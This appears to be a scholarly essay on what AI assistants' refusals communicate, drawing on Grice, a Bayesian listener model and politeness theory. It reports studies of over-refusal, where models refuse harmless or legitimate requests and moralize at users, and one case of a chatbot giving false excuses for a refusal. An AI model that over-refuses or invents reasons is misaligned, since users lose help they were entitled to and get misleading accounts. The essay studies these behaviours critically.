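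A company can become answerable for its filter's mistakes. Anderson and Pildes see no expressive harm when the wind blows the neighbours' bottles onto your lawn, and a filter's first mistaken block is a little like that. But if you have told the neighbours that their bin tips over in every storm and they leave it where it is, they are showing disregard for you. A developer shows similar disregard if it learns that its assistant refuses harmless questions about gay actors and does nothing for a year. Gay users then have a complaint, even if we call this a failure to consider people, as Blackburn would, and don't attribute any attitude to the company.

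In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court reasoned that social media platforms make expressive choices when they use their own guidelines to decide what to display. Brown (2026) suggests in *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* that the same is arguably true of an AI company that stops its chatbot from generating certain kinds of speech. However, under a test the Court set out in 1974, conduct is expressive only if someone intends a message that the audience would recognize, and users may see no message in, for example, a limit on sexual conversation. Expression under this test is close to what Anderson and Pildes call communication, so a refusal could fail the test and still express an attitude in their sense.

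### Whether a chatbot can apologize or argue

Many refusals begin with "I'm sorry". Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, in *Chatbot apologies* (2025), argue that a chatbot cannot really apologize, and that its apologies are, informally speaking, bullshit. A serious apology accepts responsibility, conveys regret and commits the speaker to doing better, all of which requires attitudes about oneself. They argue that a chatbot has no such attitudes, because it produces "I" only as an echo of other people's sentences. Chatbots also tend to apologize whenever a user complains, whether or not they made a mistake, and some keep no record of the conversation after it ends. Magnus and colleagues therefore equate a chatbot's apology with a bank's recorded message apologizing for the delay.

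They are less concerned about factual statements. Even if a chatbot can't assert anything, users can treat its output as an assertion and learn from it, just as you can use Orion's belt to find a patch of sky without believing in Orion. Pretending that an apology is real teaches users nothing about the world outside the chatbot. The same distinction applies within a refusal. "Those two medicines are dangerous together" is useful whatever produced it, but to accept "I'm not comfortable with that", the user has to imagine someone who is uncomfortable.

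Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, reaches a similar conclusion about moral argument. He follows the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people in a discussion claim that what they say is true, right and sincere, and can be asked to justify it. Monti argues that a chatbot can't support such claims because it has no experience of the world, no place in a community and no inner life. It also can't use words its developer has banned, or challenge or revise the ban. On this view, a user who objects to a refusal may get a thoughtful reply, but there is nobody to persuade.

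Philosophers disagree about how far to take this. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, go furthest. They argue that a model's sentences lack even literal meaning because the model lacks the right intentions. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that partners in a cooperative conversation respect each other, and that we would owe chatbots respect in return if they were such partners. He thinks we owe them no such respect, and concludes that they are not cooperative partners. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, hold that only someone whom others can sanction can assert anything. As Brown explains their view, losing credibility is no worse for a chatbot than for a faulty thermometer.

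Other philosophers are more open to treating AI systems as speakers or agents. *Chatting with Bots* (2024), by Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne, treats chatbots as "proto-assertors", somewhere between speakers and instruments. Brown also cites the philosopher Christian List, who thinks that an AI system could be an agent if it represented the world, had motives and acted on both. List was writing before ChatGPT and left open whether any existing system qualified.

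A refusal can express an attitude even if the sceptics are right. In Anderson and Pildes's example, music can be sad without the musician being sad. The bank's recorded apology is a more direct example. Suppose the bank plays it to callers on the English-language line but leaves callers on the Spanish line in silence. Even though the recording feels no regret, the Spanish-speaking callers could fairly feel slighted.

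Their complaint, however, would be against the bank, because an expressive harm depends on the principle behind how someone is treated, and a recording has no principles. Like the music, a refusal could send a stigmatizing signal that reflects nobody's attitude. To show that the refusal also wronged someone, a critic would have to trace it to a person, a group or perhaps a machine that can have principles.

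Most researchers hold a chatbot's owners responsible for what it says, according to *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, and Butlin and Viebahn's idea that chatbots can make "proxy assertions" on behalf of people fits this view. The same paper objects that users can't make sense of a conversation without treating the chatbot itself as the speaker. Leighton (2026), in *Do LLMs Speak?*, warns that developers could benefit from this treatment. Models are sensitive to norms without being responsible to them, and if people confuse the two, companies can avoid answering for the harm their systems do. These positions are compatible, because users may be unable to avoid hearing a refusal as the assistant's own even though the company may be responsible for it.

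### Why one refusal proves little

A refusal may be a reaction to particular words, and often it has nothing to do with anyone's values. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) cites a test of over-refusal that includes the question "What is Harry Potter's criminal history?" A model that refuses to answer is probably reacting to the words "criminal history", since a fictional character has no privacy to protect. The paper also cites a comparison of 32 models in which those with higher safety scores also refused more harmless requests (rank correlation 0.89). A refusal may thus reflect a model's general caution more than its view of the subject.

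An operator's limit or an inability can also be mistaken for a principle. Magnus and colleagues describe a user who asked a chatbot running the Llama model for links to its sources. The chatbot said it couldn't provide any and, when asked why, said that links might violate copyright or look like an endorsement. The user objected that these excuses made no sense. The chatbot then said that its training data contained no web addresses, that it had instructions not to give direct links, and that it shouldn't have mentioned copyright or neutrality. Someone who had stopped after the second reply would have thought it refused out of concern for authors' rights. The last explanation is more plausible, but it may not be true either.

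*Blind Refusal* tests whether models will help people get around rules that don't deserve obedience. In one case, a journalist under an authoritarian government asks for help evading censorship. One model gave practical advice, and another refused the same request. From the refusal alone, the journalist might wrongly conclude that the second model supports censorship.

Pattison and colleagues used an AI model to generate 1,290 such requests, involving 19 kinds of authority, from national governments to landlords and housing associations. In some, the rule was fair, and a good assistant should decline to help. In the rest, the authority was illegitimate, the rule was unjust or absurd, someone was applying it unfairly, or the user had a compelling reason for an exception. An automated check removed cases where a reasonable person might defend the rule. The researchers gave the requests, without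 operator instructions, to 18 model configurations from seven families and had another model classify the replies. Two people checked 200 of the classifications and agreed closely with the model on whether a reply helped, deflected or refused outright.

The models failed to help with 75.4% of the requests to get around bad rules. This figure includes replies that offered sympathy or suggested legal channels but didn't help the user do what they had asked about. Some readers will think a tenant is better off with advice on how to appeal, so not every such reply was a mistake. Many of the requests also called for knowledge that could be dangerous in other hands, such as how to defeat a security system. When the researchers left those requests out, the models still failed to help 59.6% of the time.

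The models did distinguish somewhat between good rules and bad ones. They helped people evade fair rules 4.2% of the time and bad rules 24.6% of the time, and the gap grew to 33 percentage points among requests that needed no dangerous knowledge. More than half of the refusals also included reasoning about whether the rule deserved obedience. That share is probably too high, because human reviewers found that the classifier detected such reasoning too readily. Still, it gives Monti's point some support, since a model can engage seriously with a user's objection to a rule and then refuse to help.

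Together, these results make it unlikely that the second model approved of censorship. It more likely refused out of a general reluctance to help people break rules, which only partly weakens when the rule is bad. That reluctance may deserve criticism, because it leaves people under unjust authorities without help, but it is a different fault from siding with the authorities.

### What a pattern can show

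Helpful replies need the same caution. xAI's Grok-4 helped with 58.0% of the requests to evade bad rules, more than any other model. But it also helped people evade fair rules 33.5% of the time, so its help to a journalist would be weak evidence that it values press freedom. Pattison and colleagues conclude that it is more permissive rather than more discerning. This is slightly harsh, since the gap between its two figures is a little wider than the average for all the models, but most of its extra helpfulness does seem to be indiscriminate. Five versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 helped with only 7.7% to 10.8% of the requests to evade bad rules. Such large differences between companies' models suggest that developers' choices matter, even if no developer wrote down a view about journalists and censors.

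A pattern can rule out explanations that a single refusal leaves open. In Case A, if the assistant refuses to discuss only the gay actors' public marriages, even when the questions avoid the word "gay" and there are no operator instructions, then a keyword, an operator's limit and an inability are all poor explanations. Having the model play other characters could help to show whose values are involved. If the refusals stop, they probably belong to the Assistant character, but if they continue across several characters, they look more like a disposition of the model.

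Any set of refusals fits more than one principle, just as Blackburn's coffee drinking does, so no pattern can identify a single principle for certain. But a pattern can show that there is no stable value behind the refusals. For example, an assistant might refuse to discuss a politician's religion when the politician has written a book about it, but agree when the only source is a rumour. Someone who saw only the refusal might admire the assistant's respect for privacy, though the other reply is inconsistent with it.

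## How a refusal implies more than it says

Few users see enough replies to find a pattern, so they interpret a single refusal much as they would interpret one from a person. If you ask a colleague whether a mutual friend is drinking again and she says "I'd rather not get into that", you probably come away believing something she didn't say. Research by philosophers and linguists on how this happens helps explain why two refusals that withhold the same answer can leave a user with very different beliefs.

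### Grice's account of conversation

The standard account comes from the philosopher Paul Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975). In his first example, someone asks how a friend is getting on in his job at a bank, and hears that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. Mentioning prison would be strange unless the speaker thought the friend might be dishonest, though she never says so. Grice called a meaning conveyed this way an implicature.

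Grice's explanation assumes that people in a conversation usually cooperate. Under his Cooperative Principle, speakers contribute what the shared purpose of the conversation requires at that point. He added more specific maxims in four groups. Under Quantity, speakers should give as much information as the conversation needs, and perhaps no more. Under Quality, they shouldn't say what they believe to be false or lack evidence for. Under Relation, they should be relevant, and under Manner, they should be clear, brief and orderly. Grice thought similar expectations apply to other kinds of cooperation. If you need four screws while mending a car, you expect your helper to hand you four, not two or six.

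How a speaker breaks a maxim affects what a hearer can infer. Someone who breaks one quietly is likely to mislead. A speaker may also break one maxim because keeping it would break another. A man helping to plan a holiday says that a friend lives "somewhere in the South of France", although he knows this is too vague to be useful. Presumably he can't be more exact without going beyond his evidence, so he implies that he doesn't know the town. Speakers can also flout a maxim, breaking it so blatantly that the hearer looks for a hidden point. Grice imagines a tutor whose reference for a philosophy job praises only the candidate's English and attendance. The tutor must know more than that, and he bothered to write, so the reader concludes that the candidate is no good at philosophy.

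Finally, a speaker can opt out, for example by saying "my lips are sealed". An open refusal looks like opting out, which is a problem for the view that refusals have implicatures. Grice held that opting out cancels an implicature, because the hearer no longer has to explain how a cooperative speaker could leave so much unsaid.

Deflections are closer to flouting. In one of Grice's examples, a guest at a genteel tea party calls Mrs. X an old bag, and after an appalled silence another guest remarks on the delightful weather. The second guest implies that nobody should discuss the first remark, and perhaps that it was a gaffe. *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (2026), an attempt to turn Grice's reasoning into a working program, includes a similar inference that a speaker who gives an irrelevant answer probably doesn't want to talk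 about the subject. The runner in Case C is in much the same position as the reader of the tutor's reference. The assistant can obviously write a training plan, but it replied at some length without giving her one, so she has to ask herself why.

Open refusals can still have implicatures, partly because of the reasons they give. Someone who says "my lips are sealed" declines to answer, but by choosing those words over "I have no idea" she implies that there is a secret. In *Omissive Implicature*, Swanson (2016) argues that not saying something can also implicate that the speaker lacked sufficient reason, all things considered, to say it. He discusses a spokesman for U.S. Steel who was asked whether convict labourers lay buried at a certain site and replied "possibly, quite possibly", but that he was unable to say that there were. The spokesman's job explains why he didn't say yes, but not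 why he left out the natural hedge "and possibly not", and Swanson concludes that he was conceding the point off the record. *Saying (nothing) and conversational implicatures* (2023) goes further and holds that a speaker can implicate something by saying nothing at all.

### What does not count as an implicature

People can learn things from a refusal that are not implicatures. Some are entailments, which must be true if the sentence is true. "I don't guess about anyone's private life" entails that the assistant doesn't guess about this actor's. Others are presuppositions, which a sentence takes for granted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* points out that you can't properly answer "Have you cheated again?" with a yes or a no unless you have cheated before. A presupposition in a refusal can give away what the assistant is trying to withhold. "I can't discuss the actor's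 homosexuality" takes it for granted that the actor is gay, while "I can't discuss whether the actor is gay" does not.

Listeners also pick up evidence about a speaker that the speaker isn't trying to convey. Wu and Cai (2026), in *A model of rational interlocutors*, describe an experiment in which British listeners heard words such as "bonnet" in different accents. They were more likely to think of part of a car if the accent was British, and of a hat if it was American. They used the accent to infer where the speaker came from, though the speaker wasn't trying to tell them. *The social cost of maxims violation* (2021) notes that people's impressions of a speaker's character usually don't depend on what the speaker meant to convey, and argues that obeying or breaking Grice's maxims also affects those impressions. A user who decides from a clumsy refusal that the company must be timid is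 making the same kind of inference.

The distinction matters because speakers have some authority over what they meant, so they can withdraw an implicature by explaining that they didn't mean it. They don't have that authority over evidence. If a woman with a strong Glasgow accent says she isn't Scottish, her listeners will weigh her word against her accent.

### Case A, line by line

Grice required that a hearer be able to work out a conversational implicature by argument, even if in practice she grasps it at once. In Case A, a user asks whether an actor is gay. The assistant replies that it can't speculate about anyone's sexual orientation and offers to talk about the actor's films. The user could reason as follows:

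1. The assistant didn't say "yes", "no" or "I don't know", though any of these would have answered my question.
2. It is still cooperating in other ways, since it responded to what I asked, gave a reason and suggested another topic.
3. It can't mean "can't" literally, because it speculates about plenty of other things, such as whether the actor will win an award.
4. It would refuse to speculate about this only if it thought that something about sexual orientation made guessing wrong.
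5. It can expect me to see this, and it has done nothing to stop me from thinking it.
6. So it implicates that guessing about sexual orientation is wrong in a way that most guessing isn't.

The offer to discuss films adds little, because ordinary politeness explains it. *Conversational Implicatures* (2025) gives a similar derivation for a woman who declines a cup of coffee, in which one premise is that the hearer expects her to be sociable about it.

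This conclusion is much weaker than "being gay is shameful". Guessing might be wrong for any of several reasons, from respect for privacy to the idea that being gay is a disgrace. Grice held that if several explanations would each make sense of what a speaker said, the implicature is only that one or another of them is true, and if the list of explanations is open-ended, the implicature is equally vague. A user who complains that the assistant called being gay shameful has therefore picked one explanation from the list, and so has a developer who insists that the reply conveyed only respect for privacy.

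The user might also conclude that the actor is gay. By Swanson's reasoning about omissions, the user may think the assistant would have had no reason to withhold the answer if the actor were straight. This inference works only if the assistant would have given a plain answer about a straight actor. If it declines such questions about everyone, its refusal is not evidence of this actor's sexuality.

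### How the wording changes the implicature

If the assistant says "I don't know" instead, ignorance fully explains why it didn't answer. The argument stops at the fourth step, and the user has no reason to look for an opinion about gay people. But the explanation has to be believable. If the actor has talked about his husband in well-known interviews, the user will suspect that the assistant is pretending and wonder what it thought it had to hide.

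Saying "I don't guess about anyone's private life" also blocks the unwelcome conclusion, because it states a rule that covers straight people too, along with divorces and illnesses. It still implies that the actor's orientation is a private matter, which would be odd if the actor had come out on television. It also commits the assistant to a rule that the user can test by asking it to guess about somebody else's marriage.

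"That would be harmful" is the worst of these replies because the user has to work out who would be harmed and why. She may not see how saying that an actor is straight could hurt anyone, and so conclude that the actor is gay and that being known as gay harms a person. The wording leaves open whether that harm comes from other people's hostility or from something bad about being gay. "Guessing could expose someone to harassment" is better because it puts the blame on the harassers.

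Swapping in a synonym changes the implicature much less. Grice noticed that when an implicature depends on what a speaker says rather than how she says it, rewording the sentence usually preserves it. An assistant that calls the question "delicate" implies much the same as one that calls it "sensitive". The replies above have different implicatures because they give different reasons.

### Taking an implicature back

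Cancellation is Grice's best-known test for an implicature. Walczak (2016), in *On explicatures, cancellability and cancellation*, quotes his later wording, in which a speaker can add "but not p" or "I do not mean to imply that p", where p is what the hearer would otherwise infer. If you tell a driver who has run out of petrol that there is a garage round the corner, you imply that it is open, but you can add "but it's closed" without contradicting yourself. By contrast, the word "but" in "she was poor but she was honest" signals that poverty and honesty don't usually go together, so adding that poor people are usually honest would conflict with the speaker's own use of "but".

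The assistant in Case A could add, "I'd say the same about a straight actor, and there's nothing shameful about being either." This wouldn't contradict its refusal, so the refusal's literal meaning didn't include the idea that being gay is shameful. Context can also cancel an implicature. If a film-trivia service displays a notice that its assistant answers only questions about plots, the assistant's refusal to discuss an actor's love life implies nothing about gay people.

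A user may not believe the added words, however. Walczak stresses that Grice's test is a thought experiment for people who study language, and that Grice did not treat passing it as conclusive. Grice also noticed that reassurance can backfire. If you ask whether something is true, and the other person says that it is, that it is certain, and that there is every kind of evidence for it, you may start to doubt it. An assistant that insists at length that being gay is perfectly fine could raise similar doubts, much like the signs welcoming Jews to public restrooms in Anderson and Pildes's example. Briefly stating the real reason for refusing is probably safer.

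### The listener model

Grice's method lets the user list possible explanations for a refusal, but not judge how likely each one is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a more serious problem: his reasoning also predicts implications that sentences don't have. "Some athletes smoke" usually implies that not all of them do, supposedly because a speaker who thought they all did would have said so. By the same reasoning, the speaker must also be denying that *several* athletes smoke, but hardly anyone takes the sentence that way. The derivation seems to work mostly because we already know what the sentence implies. Someone who claims to have derived contempt from a refusal may likewise have assumed it from the start.

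Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, replaced the argument with a calculation. Their hearer starts with prior beliefs about what the speaker is likely to mean, and then considers how likely the speaker would be to choose these words in each case. Bayes' rule combines the two:

belief after hearing the words = (prior belief × chance of those words) ÷ (the sum of these products over all the possibilities)

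Suppose a speaker is looking at a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. She says "blue", and you have to guess which object she means. The model assumes that speakers favour words that fit fewer objects. If she meant the circle, she would say "circle" two-thirds of the time, because it fits only that object, and "blue" the other third. If she meant the blue square, she would say "blue" half the time, because "square" also fits two objects. If you started out thinking all three objects were equally likely, you should now be 60% confident that she means the blue square.

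Frank and Goodman tested the model on 745 people recruited online. Some bet on which word a speaker would use for an object. Others bet on which object a speaker meant by a word they didn't know, which measured people's prior beliefs. The rest bet on which object the speaker meant by a familiar word. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with this last group's average bets, and 0.87 after the researchers removed the easy cases, in which the model predicted a bet of 0 or 100. Picking out shapes is much simpler than interpreting a refusal. Frank and Goodman's model is the basic version of the Rational Speech Act (RSA) framework. *Practical introduction to RSA* (2021) explains that hearers in this framework reason about how speakers choose their words, and speakers reason about how hearers will interpret them. The basic model has three layers of such reasoning.

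We can use the same rule to weigh the possible reasons for a refusal, although this goes beyond its original purpose. Frank and Goodman's participants wanted to know what the speaker meant. The user in Case A also wants to know why the assistant declined, so she will draw on any evidence she has about the assistant, as well as what it was trying to convey.

Suppose she can think of three reasons for the refusal: the assistant has a privacy rule that covers everyone, it treats being gay as damaging, or it doesn't know the answer. The assistant tells her the question is "too sensitive". Later she sees it readily say that somebody else is straight. The prior beliefs and chances in this table are invented, and the calculated beliefs may not sum to exactly 1 because of rounding.

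| Possible reason | Prior belief | Chance of saying "too sensitive" | Belief after the refusal | Chance of readily calling someone straight | Belief after both replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy rule for everyone | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| View that being gay is damaging | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.9 | 0.78 |
| Lack of knowledge | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.2 | 0.09 |

For the view that being gay is damaging, the prior belief times the chance of the wording is 0.10 × 0.8, or 0.08. The products for the other two reasons are 0.25 and 0.04, so the total is 0.37, and the updated probability of the insulting explanation is 0.08 divided by 0.37, or about 0.22. The user's suspicion has more than doubled, mostly because ignorance now looks less likely, since an assistant that didn't know would probably have said so. But a privacy rule is still about three times as likely as the insulting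 explanation, so she doesn't yet have enough evidence to take offence.

In the second reply, the assistant says that someone is straight, which it would hardly ever do if it had a privacy rule for everyone. This makes the privacy explanation much less likely, and her belief that the assistant treats being gay as damaging rises to 0.78.

With these numbers, the contrast between the two replies raises the suspicion more than the wording does. The phrase "too sensitive" alone raises it from 0.10 to 0.22. The contrast alone, with a refusal that gave no clue to the assistant's reasons, would raise it to 0.46. A developer that reworded its assistant's refusals but kept the unequal treatment would leave the larger part of the problem in place.

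A disclaimer also does less to cancel the implication once the user has noticed the contrast. Suppose the assistant now adds that there is nothing wrong with being gay. Suppose also that it is twice as likely to say this if it refused because of privacy or ignorance as it is if it treats being gay as damaging. Her suspicion that it holds the damaging view falls only from 0.78 to 0.64, because the words are easy to say and an assistant with that view might well say them too.

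The result also depends on which reasons she thinks of. She might remember that some models react to particular words, and add the possibility that this one refuses any question containing the word "gay". Say she gives this a prior of 0.2 and scales the other three down to make room. Such an assistant might say "too sensitive" half the time, and would call someone straight 90% of the time. After both replies, her belief in the insulting explanation is 0.35 instead of 0.78, and the keyword explanation is the most likely at 0.55. Blackburn would approve, since he allows us to attribute a bad principle only when no other explanation is credible. But the user has to think of the other explanations herself, and someone who has never heard of keyword reactions will end up at 0.78.

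### Stock phrases

However, "that's too sensitive" may be a stock phrase that the assistant would have used whatever its reason for refusing. Listeners do make allowances when a speaker may not have chosen their words for a reason. Wu and Cai describe an experiment by Grodner and Sedivy in which people followed instructions such as "pick up the tall cup". Listeners normally find the tall cup faster when there is also a short one, because they assume the speaker said "tall" to tell the two apart. Another group was told that their speaker had an impairment that caused language and social problems, and this speaker also mislabelled objects and gave needlessly long descriptions. In that group the effect disappeared, apparently because the listeners no longer believed the speaker had chosen "tall" for a reason.

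A user who has seen the assistant call tax, football and gay actors "too sensitive" should draw the same conclusion. In the listener model, the assistant is then equally likely to use the phrase whatever its reason for refusing, so her suspicion stays at 0.10.

But the objection applies only to inferences from the wording, and only for users who know that the phrase is a formula. These users' suspicion still rises to 0.46 if the assistant goes on to call someone straight. Users can also draw inferences from which questions get the formula. If an assistant gives the same sentence to people who want to build a bomb and to people who ask about a gay actor, the sentence implies very little, but users can see that the two questions have ended up in the same category.

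A formulaic refusal also tells users little, so it leaves them with whatever they suspected before they asked. Similarly, in Wu and Cai's Bayesian model, people who trust a speaker's words less rely more on what they already expected. For example, listeners who hear "the mother gave the candle the daughter" are more likely to supply a missing "to" if the speaker has a foreign accent.

### Whether users treat an assistant as cooperative

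Grice's reasoning assumes that the speaker is cooperating, and users may not assume this of a machine. Mayn, Loy and Demberg (2024), in *Capable but not cooperative?*, found some evidence that they don't. People read less into an ambiguous message when they believed it came from ChatGPT rather than from an adult, even though they rated ChatGPT's ability to communicate highly. *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance* (2025) similarly concludes from people's brain responses to irony that they only partly treat an AI system as having intentions.

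Other evidence shows that people fill in what an assistant leaves out. Das, Demberg and Feit (2026), in *Must AI Spell It Out?*, had 114 people monitor four simulated drones with the help of a voice assistant. One version of the assistant always gave full alerts, such as "drone 3, battery low". The other shortened this to "battery low" when the person's briefing had given them reason to expect which drone it would be. People who used the second version resolved its shortened alerts almost as often as its full ones (the gap was 2.6 percentage points), and about half a second sooner. When an alert was ambiguous, they were more likely to pick a particular problem first the more strongly they had expected it, as the listener model would predict.

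These findings are compatible. The drone assistant was clearly trying to help, and its users had a practical reason to work out what it meant. An assistant that refuses is withholding help, so its user has less reason to interpret it charitably. Experimenters have separately studied, by direct tests, how people interpret robots' replies in conversation.

Hearers can draw conclusions even from an uncooperative speaker. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a prosecutor asks a defendant whether he was in the bank on the day of the robbery, and the defendant answers that he took his mother to the hospital that day. He implies that he wasn't at the bank, although nobody in the courtroom should assume he is trying to help the prosecutor. Similarly, a user who thinks her assistant speaks for a nervous company can ask what worry led to the refusal.

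The implicature does fail if the user thinks that the assistant had no reason, or that it wasn't able to do better. Wu and Cai mention a study in which a speaker looked into a refrigerator and reported bananas and apples but left out the pears. When the speaker was not a native speaker of the language, people were about twice as likely to attribute the omission to inability rather than unwillingness. Users may make similar allowances for language models. According to *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony*, people expect these models to have good grammar but unreliable facts. In the listener model, such users would start with a stronger belief that the assistant is ignorant. This helps the assistant only as long as it seems ignorant, and a confident statement about somebody else's sexuality would make its ignorance hard to believe.

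### Different audiences

Two users can also take different messages from the same words because they start with different beliefs. A user who has often heard people use "sensitive" as a polite word for "shameful" might initially give a probability of 0.3 to the view that being gay is damaging, 0.4 to a privacy rule and 0.3 to ignorance. The refusal raises the first probability to 0.51. A more trusting user might start with 0.01, 0.55 and 0.44 for the same explanations, and the same refusal raises the first to only about 0.02, so each user would think the other had badly misread it.

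A single refusal can therefore communicate different things to different users. But differences in prior beliefs don't make all interpretations equally good, because the contrast moves both users in the same direction. After the assistant readily calls someone straight, the wary user's suspicion rises to 0.93 and the trusting user's to 0.24. The trusting user still doubts the insulting explanation, but he now considers it about ten times as likely as he did after the refusal.

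Under Grice's theory, unlike the listener model, a hearer can work out an implicature only from background knowledge that both sides have, and that both know or assume they share. If the developer doesn't know that some gay users hear "too sensitive" as "shameful", those users are drawing their own conclusion, and the assistant has not implicated it. Suppose the users then explain this to the developer, the developer acknowledges it, and the assistant keeps using the phrase. The users now have better grounds for treating "shameful" as part of what the refusal implies, because both sides share the background knowledge.

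## What a refusal says about the person asking

In Case A, the assistant declines to say whether an actor is gay, and the user who asked may feel that it has called her nosy. Linguists explain this discomfort with the idea of face, a person's claim to other people's good opinion and to freedom from interference. The sociologist Erving Goffman popularized the term, and the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson built a theory of politeness on it in *Politeness* (1987).

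### Two kinds of face

Brown and Levinson divide face into positive face, a person's wish for others to value her and approve of what she wants, and negative face, her wish to act without interference. Refusing a request threatens both. If a friend refuses to lend you her car, you may worry that she thinks less of you for asking, and you can't make the trip you had planned.

People tend to soften their refusals. Before refusing to lend you her car, a friend might apologize, say she's not sure she can manage it this week, or explain that her brother needs it. These phrases protect your face but damage hers somewhat, because she is admitting that she has let you down. She could instead protect her own face and damage yours by saying that you are a terrible driver. Even a helpful suggestion, such as taking the train, can annoy you a little, because she is telling you what to do.

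In Brown and Levinson's theory, how much a refusal needs softening depends on how well the two people know each other, which of them has more power, and how much is at stake. An assistant is hard to place on these scales because it is supposed to serve the user but also controls whether she gets what she asked for. Other scholars doubt that the theory fits every culture, and a reply that sounds rude to one user may seem merely clear to another.

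### Who gets the blame

How much a refusal hurts also depends on the reason the assistant gives. Suppose a user asks for the mayor's personal mobile number. The assistant could refuse in four ways.

| Rationale | Example reply | Where the blame falls |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | "I don't have her number." | The assistant |
| Rule | "My guidelines don't allow me to give out private numbers." | The company that wrote the rule |
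| Ethical judgment | "It's inappropriate to contact someone on her private phone." | The user |
| None | "I can't help with that." | Nobody openly, so the user has to guess |

Li and colleagues sort refusals into these four categories, drawing on older research into how people account for their own behaviour. A refusal based on an ethical judgment usually does the most damage to the user's positive face, and one based on inability does the least, provided that inability is the real reason.

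The categories are only a rough guide to whether a refusal blames the user, though. "She hasn't made that number public, and strangers might harass her" is an ethical reason that doesn't accuse the user of anything. A refusal that cites a rule can also sound judgmental. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a user asks how to get onto popular dating apps for casual sex. Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, replied that its design prevented it from promoting casual sexual encounters, and then advised "using caution and prioritizing safety". The researchers class this as a rule-based refusal, but the user could easily hear it as disapproval of their sex life.

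A bare refusal such as "I can't help with that" contains no insult, but it doesn't reassure the user either. If she was already embarrassed about asking, it gives her no reason to think her embarrassment is misplaced.

### How assistants turn down harmful requests

In August 2026, Li and colleagues published a detailed count of how often assistants give each kind of reason. They used 200 harmful requests covering 14 categories of harm, including violent crime, hate, defamation and self-harm. Of these, 132 came from SORRY-Bench, a collection made for testing refusals, and 68 came from real conversations with chatbots.

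For each reply, the researchers first recorded whether the model had done what the user asked. If it hadn't, they recorded its main reason. When a reply gave several reasons, they counted the one closest to the words of refusal. Finally, they noted whether the refusal was open or implied, and which of 11 other features it contained, such as an apology, sympathy, disapproval or an offer of different help.

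Two of the researchers independently coded 100 replies. They agreed every time on the first two layers and almost always on the third, where their average kappa was 0.95. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect.) OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then coded all 3,200 replies. On the 100 test replies, it matched the humans well on reasons (0.86) and apologies (0.93), less well on disapproval (0.79), and only moderately on suggestions that the user do something more virtuous instead (0.59). The humans had developed the definitions through several rounds of practice and discussion, so their near-perfect agreement is a little less impressive, and an ordinary user might not notice the same things.

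The models gave an ethical reason in 70% of refusals, gave no reason in 23%, cited a rule in 6% and claimed inability in 1%. Older and newer models differed. OpenAI's GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models from Meta mostly refused without giving a reason, often in nearly identical words. Most of the others usually gave ethical reasons, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 92% of the time.

The 70% figure overstates how often models blamed the user, since an ethical reason can be as mild as saying the model won't write something that humiliates people. Li and colleagues counted disapproval separately, and only when a reply explicitly described the request or the intention behind it as wrong. By this measure, the three models that favoured bare refusals expressed disapproval in 4% to 11% of their refusals, compared with 55% to 91% for the other 13.

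The models did little to soften this. None of them hedged, and only 3% of refusals began with an explanation. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models from early 2024 apologized in over 90% of their refusals, but their models from early 2026 did so in only 0% to 4%. OpenAI's models also became more disapproving over this period. GPT-4o apologized in 94% of its refusals and expressed disapproval in 4%, while GPT-5.3 apologized in 4% and expressed disapproval in 61%. Other developers' models don't fit this trend. The Llama models never apologized, and Qwen3-32B, a Chinese model from 2025, still apologized in 61% of its refusals.

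Instead of apologizing, models often offered to help with something else (55% of refusals) or supplied other information (39%). Li and colleagues conclude that models protect their own image as moral authorities at the expense of the user's face. This is a fair description of the replies that scold, but less so of the ones that help. Someone who wanted to reach the mayor will probably find her office's phone number more useful than an apology.

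A year earlier, the linguist Michele Zappavigna had described a similar tendency to moralize. *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’* (Zappavigna, 2025) analysed a collection of chatbot refusals using appraisal, a method for classifying the language people use to evaluate things. The refusals tended to open apologetically and then make the matter more serious by bringing in propriety, or whether someone's behaviour is morally acceptable. Together with the later figures, this suggests that some developers' newer models have dropped the apologetic opening but kept the moral evaluation. The opening may not have helped much, since a model that says "I'm sorry, but that's unethical" is still blaming the user.

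### Concern that sounds like a diagnosis

Disapproval matters most when the user is already ashamed. Li and colleagues found that models' refusals contained the most apology and sympathy, and the least disapproval, when requests were about suicide and self-harm. About 40% of these refusals still expressed disapproval. The researchers find this worrying because people who think about harming themselves often blame themselves already, and British clinical guidance tells professionals to be non-judgmental.

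Two replies from Mistral 7B, a small model, illustrate the difference. When a user asked how to end their life, the model said it was sorry they were struggling, told them there was hope and gave them a helpline. When another user asked for help making something to hurt themselves with, it called self-harm "a destructive behavior". It withheld the dangerous information both times, but the researchers counted only the "destructive behavior" remark as disapproval. That remark is fairly mild, and the 40% figure comes from just 15 requests per model, so it doesn't show that assistants routinely berate suicidal people. But the first reply shows that a model can refuse without such a remark.

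A sympathetic refusal can also judge the user. When a user asked where to stab someone in order to paralyse them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused and recommended a mental health professional if the user was having thoughts of harming others. When another user asked for chatrooms that distribute child sexual abuse material, Claude Opus 4.6 refused and offered a confidential helpline for people struggling with attraction to children. Both replies count as sympathetic under the coding scheme, but Li and colleagues argue that they pathologize the user by treating a bad request as a symptom, which can be as insulting as open criticism.

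Their objection is stronger for the question about stabbing, since the user might be writing a thriller. Someone looking for child abuse material may well need the helpline, and giving them the number could do more good than condemning them. The runner in Case C has the clearest complaint, because she asked for nothing harmful and the assistant still sent her to a healthcare provider.

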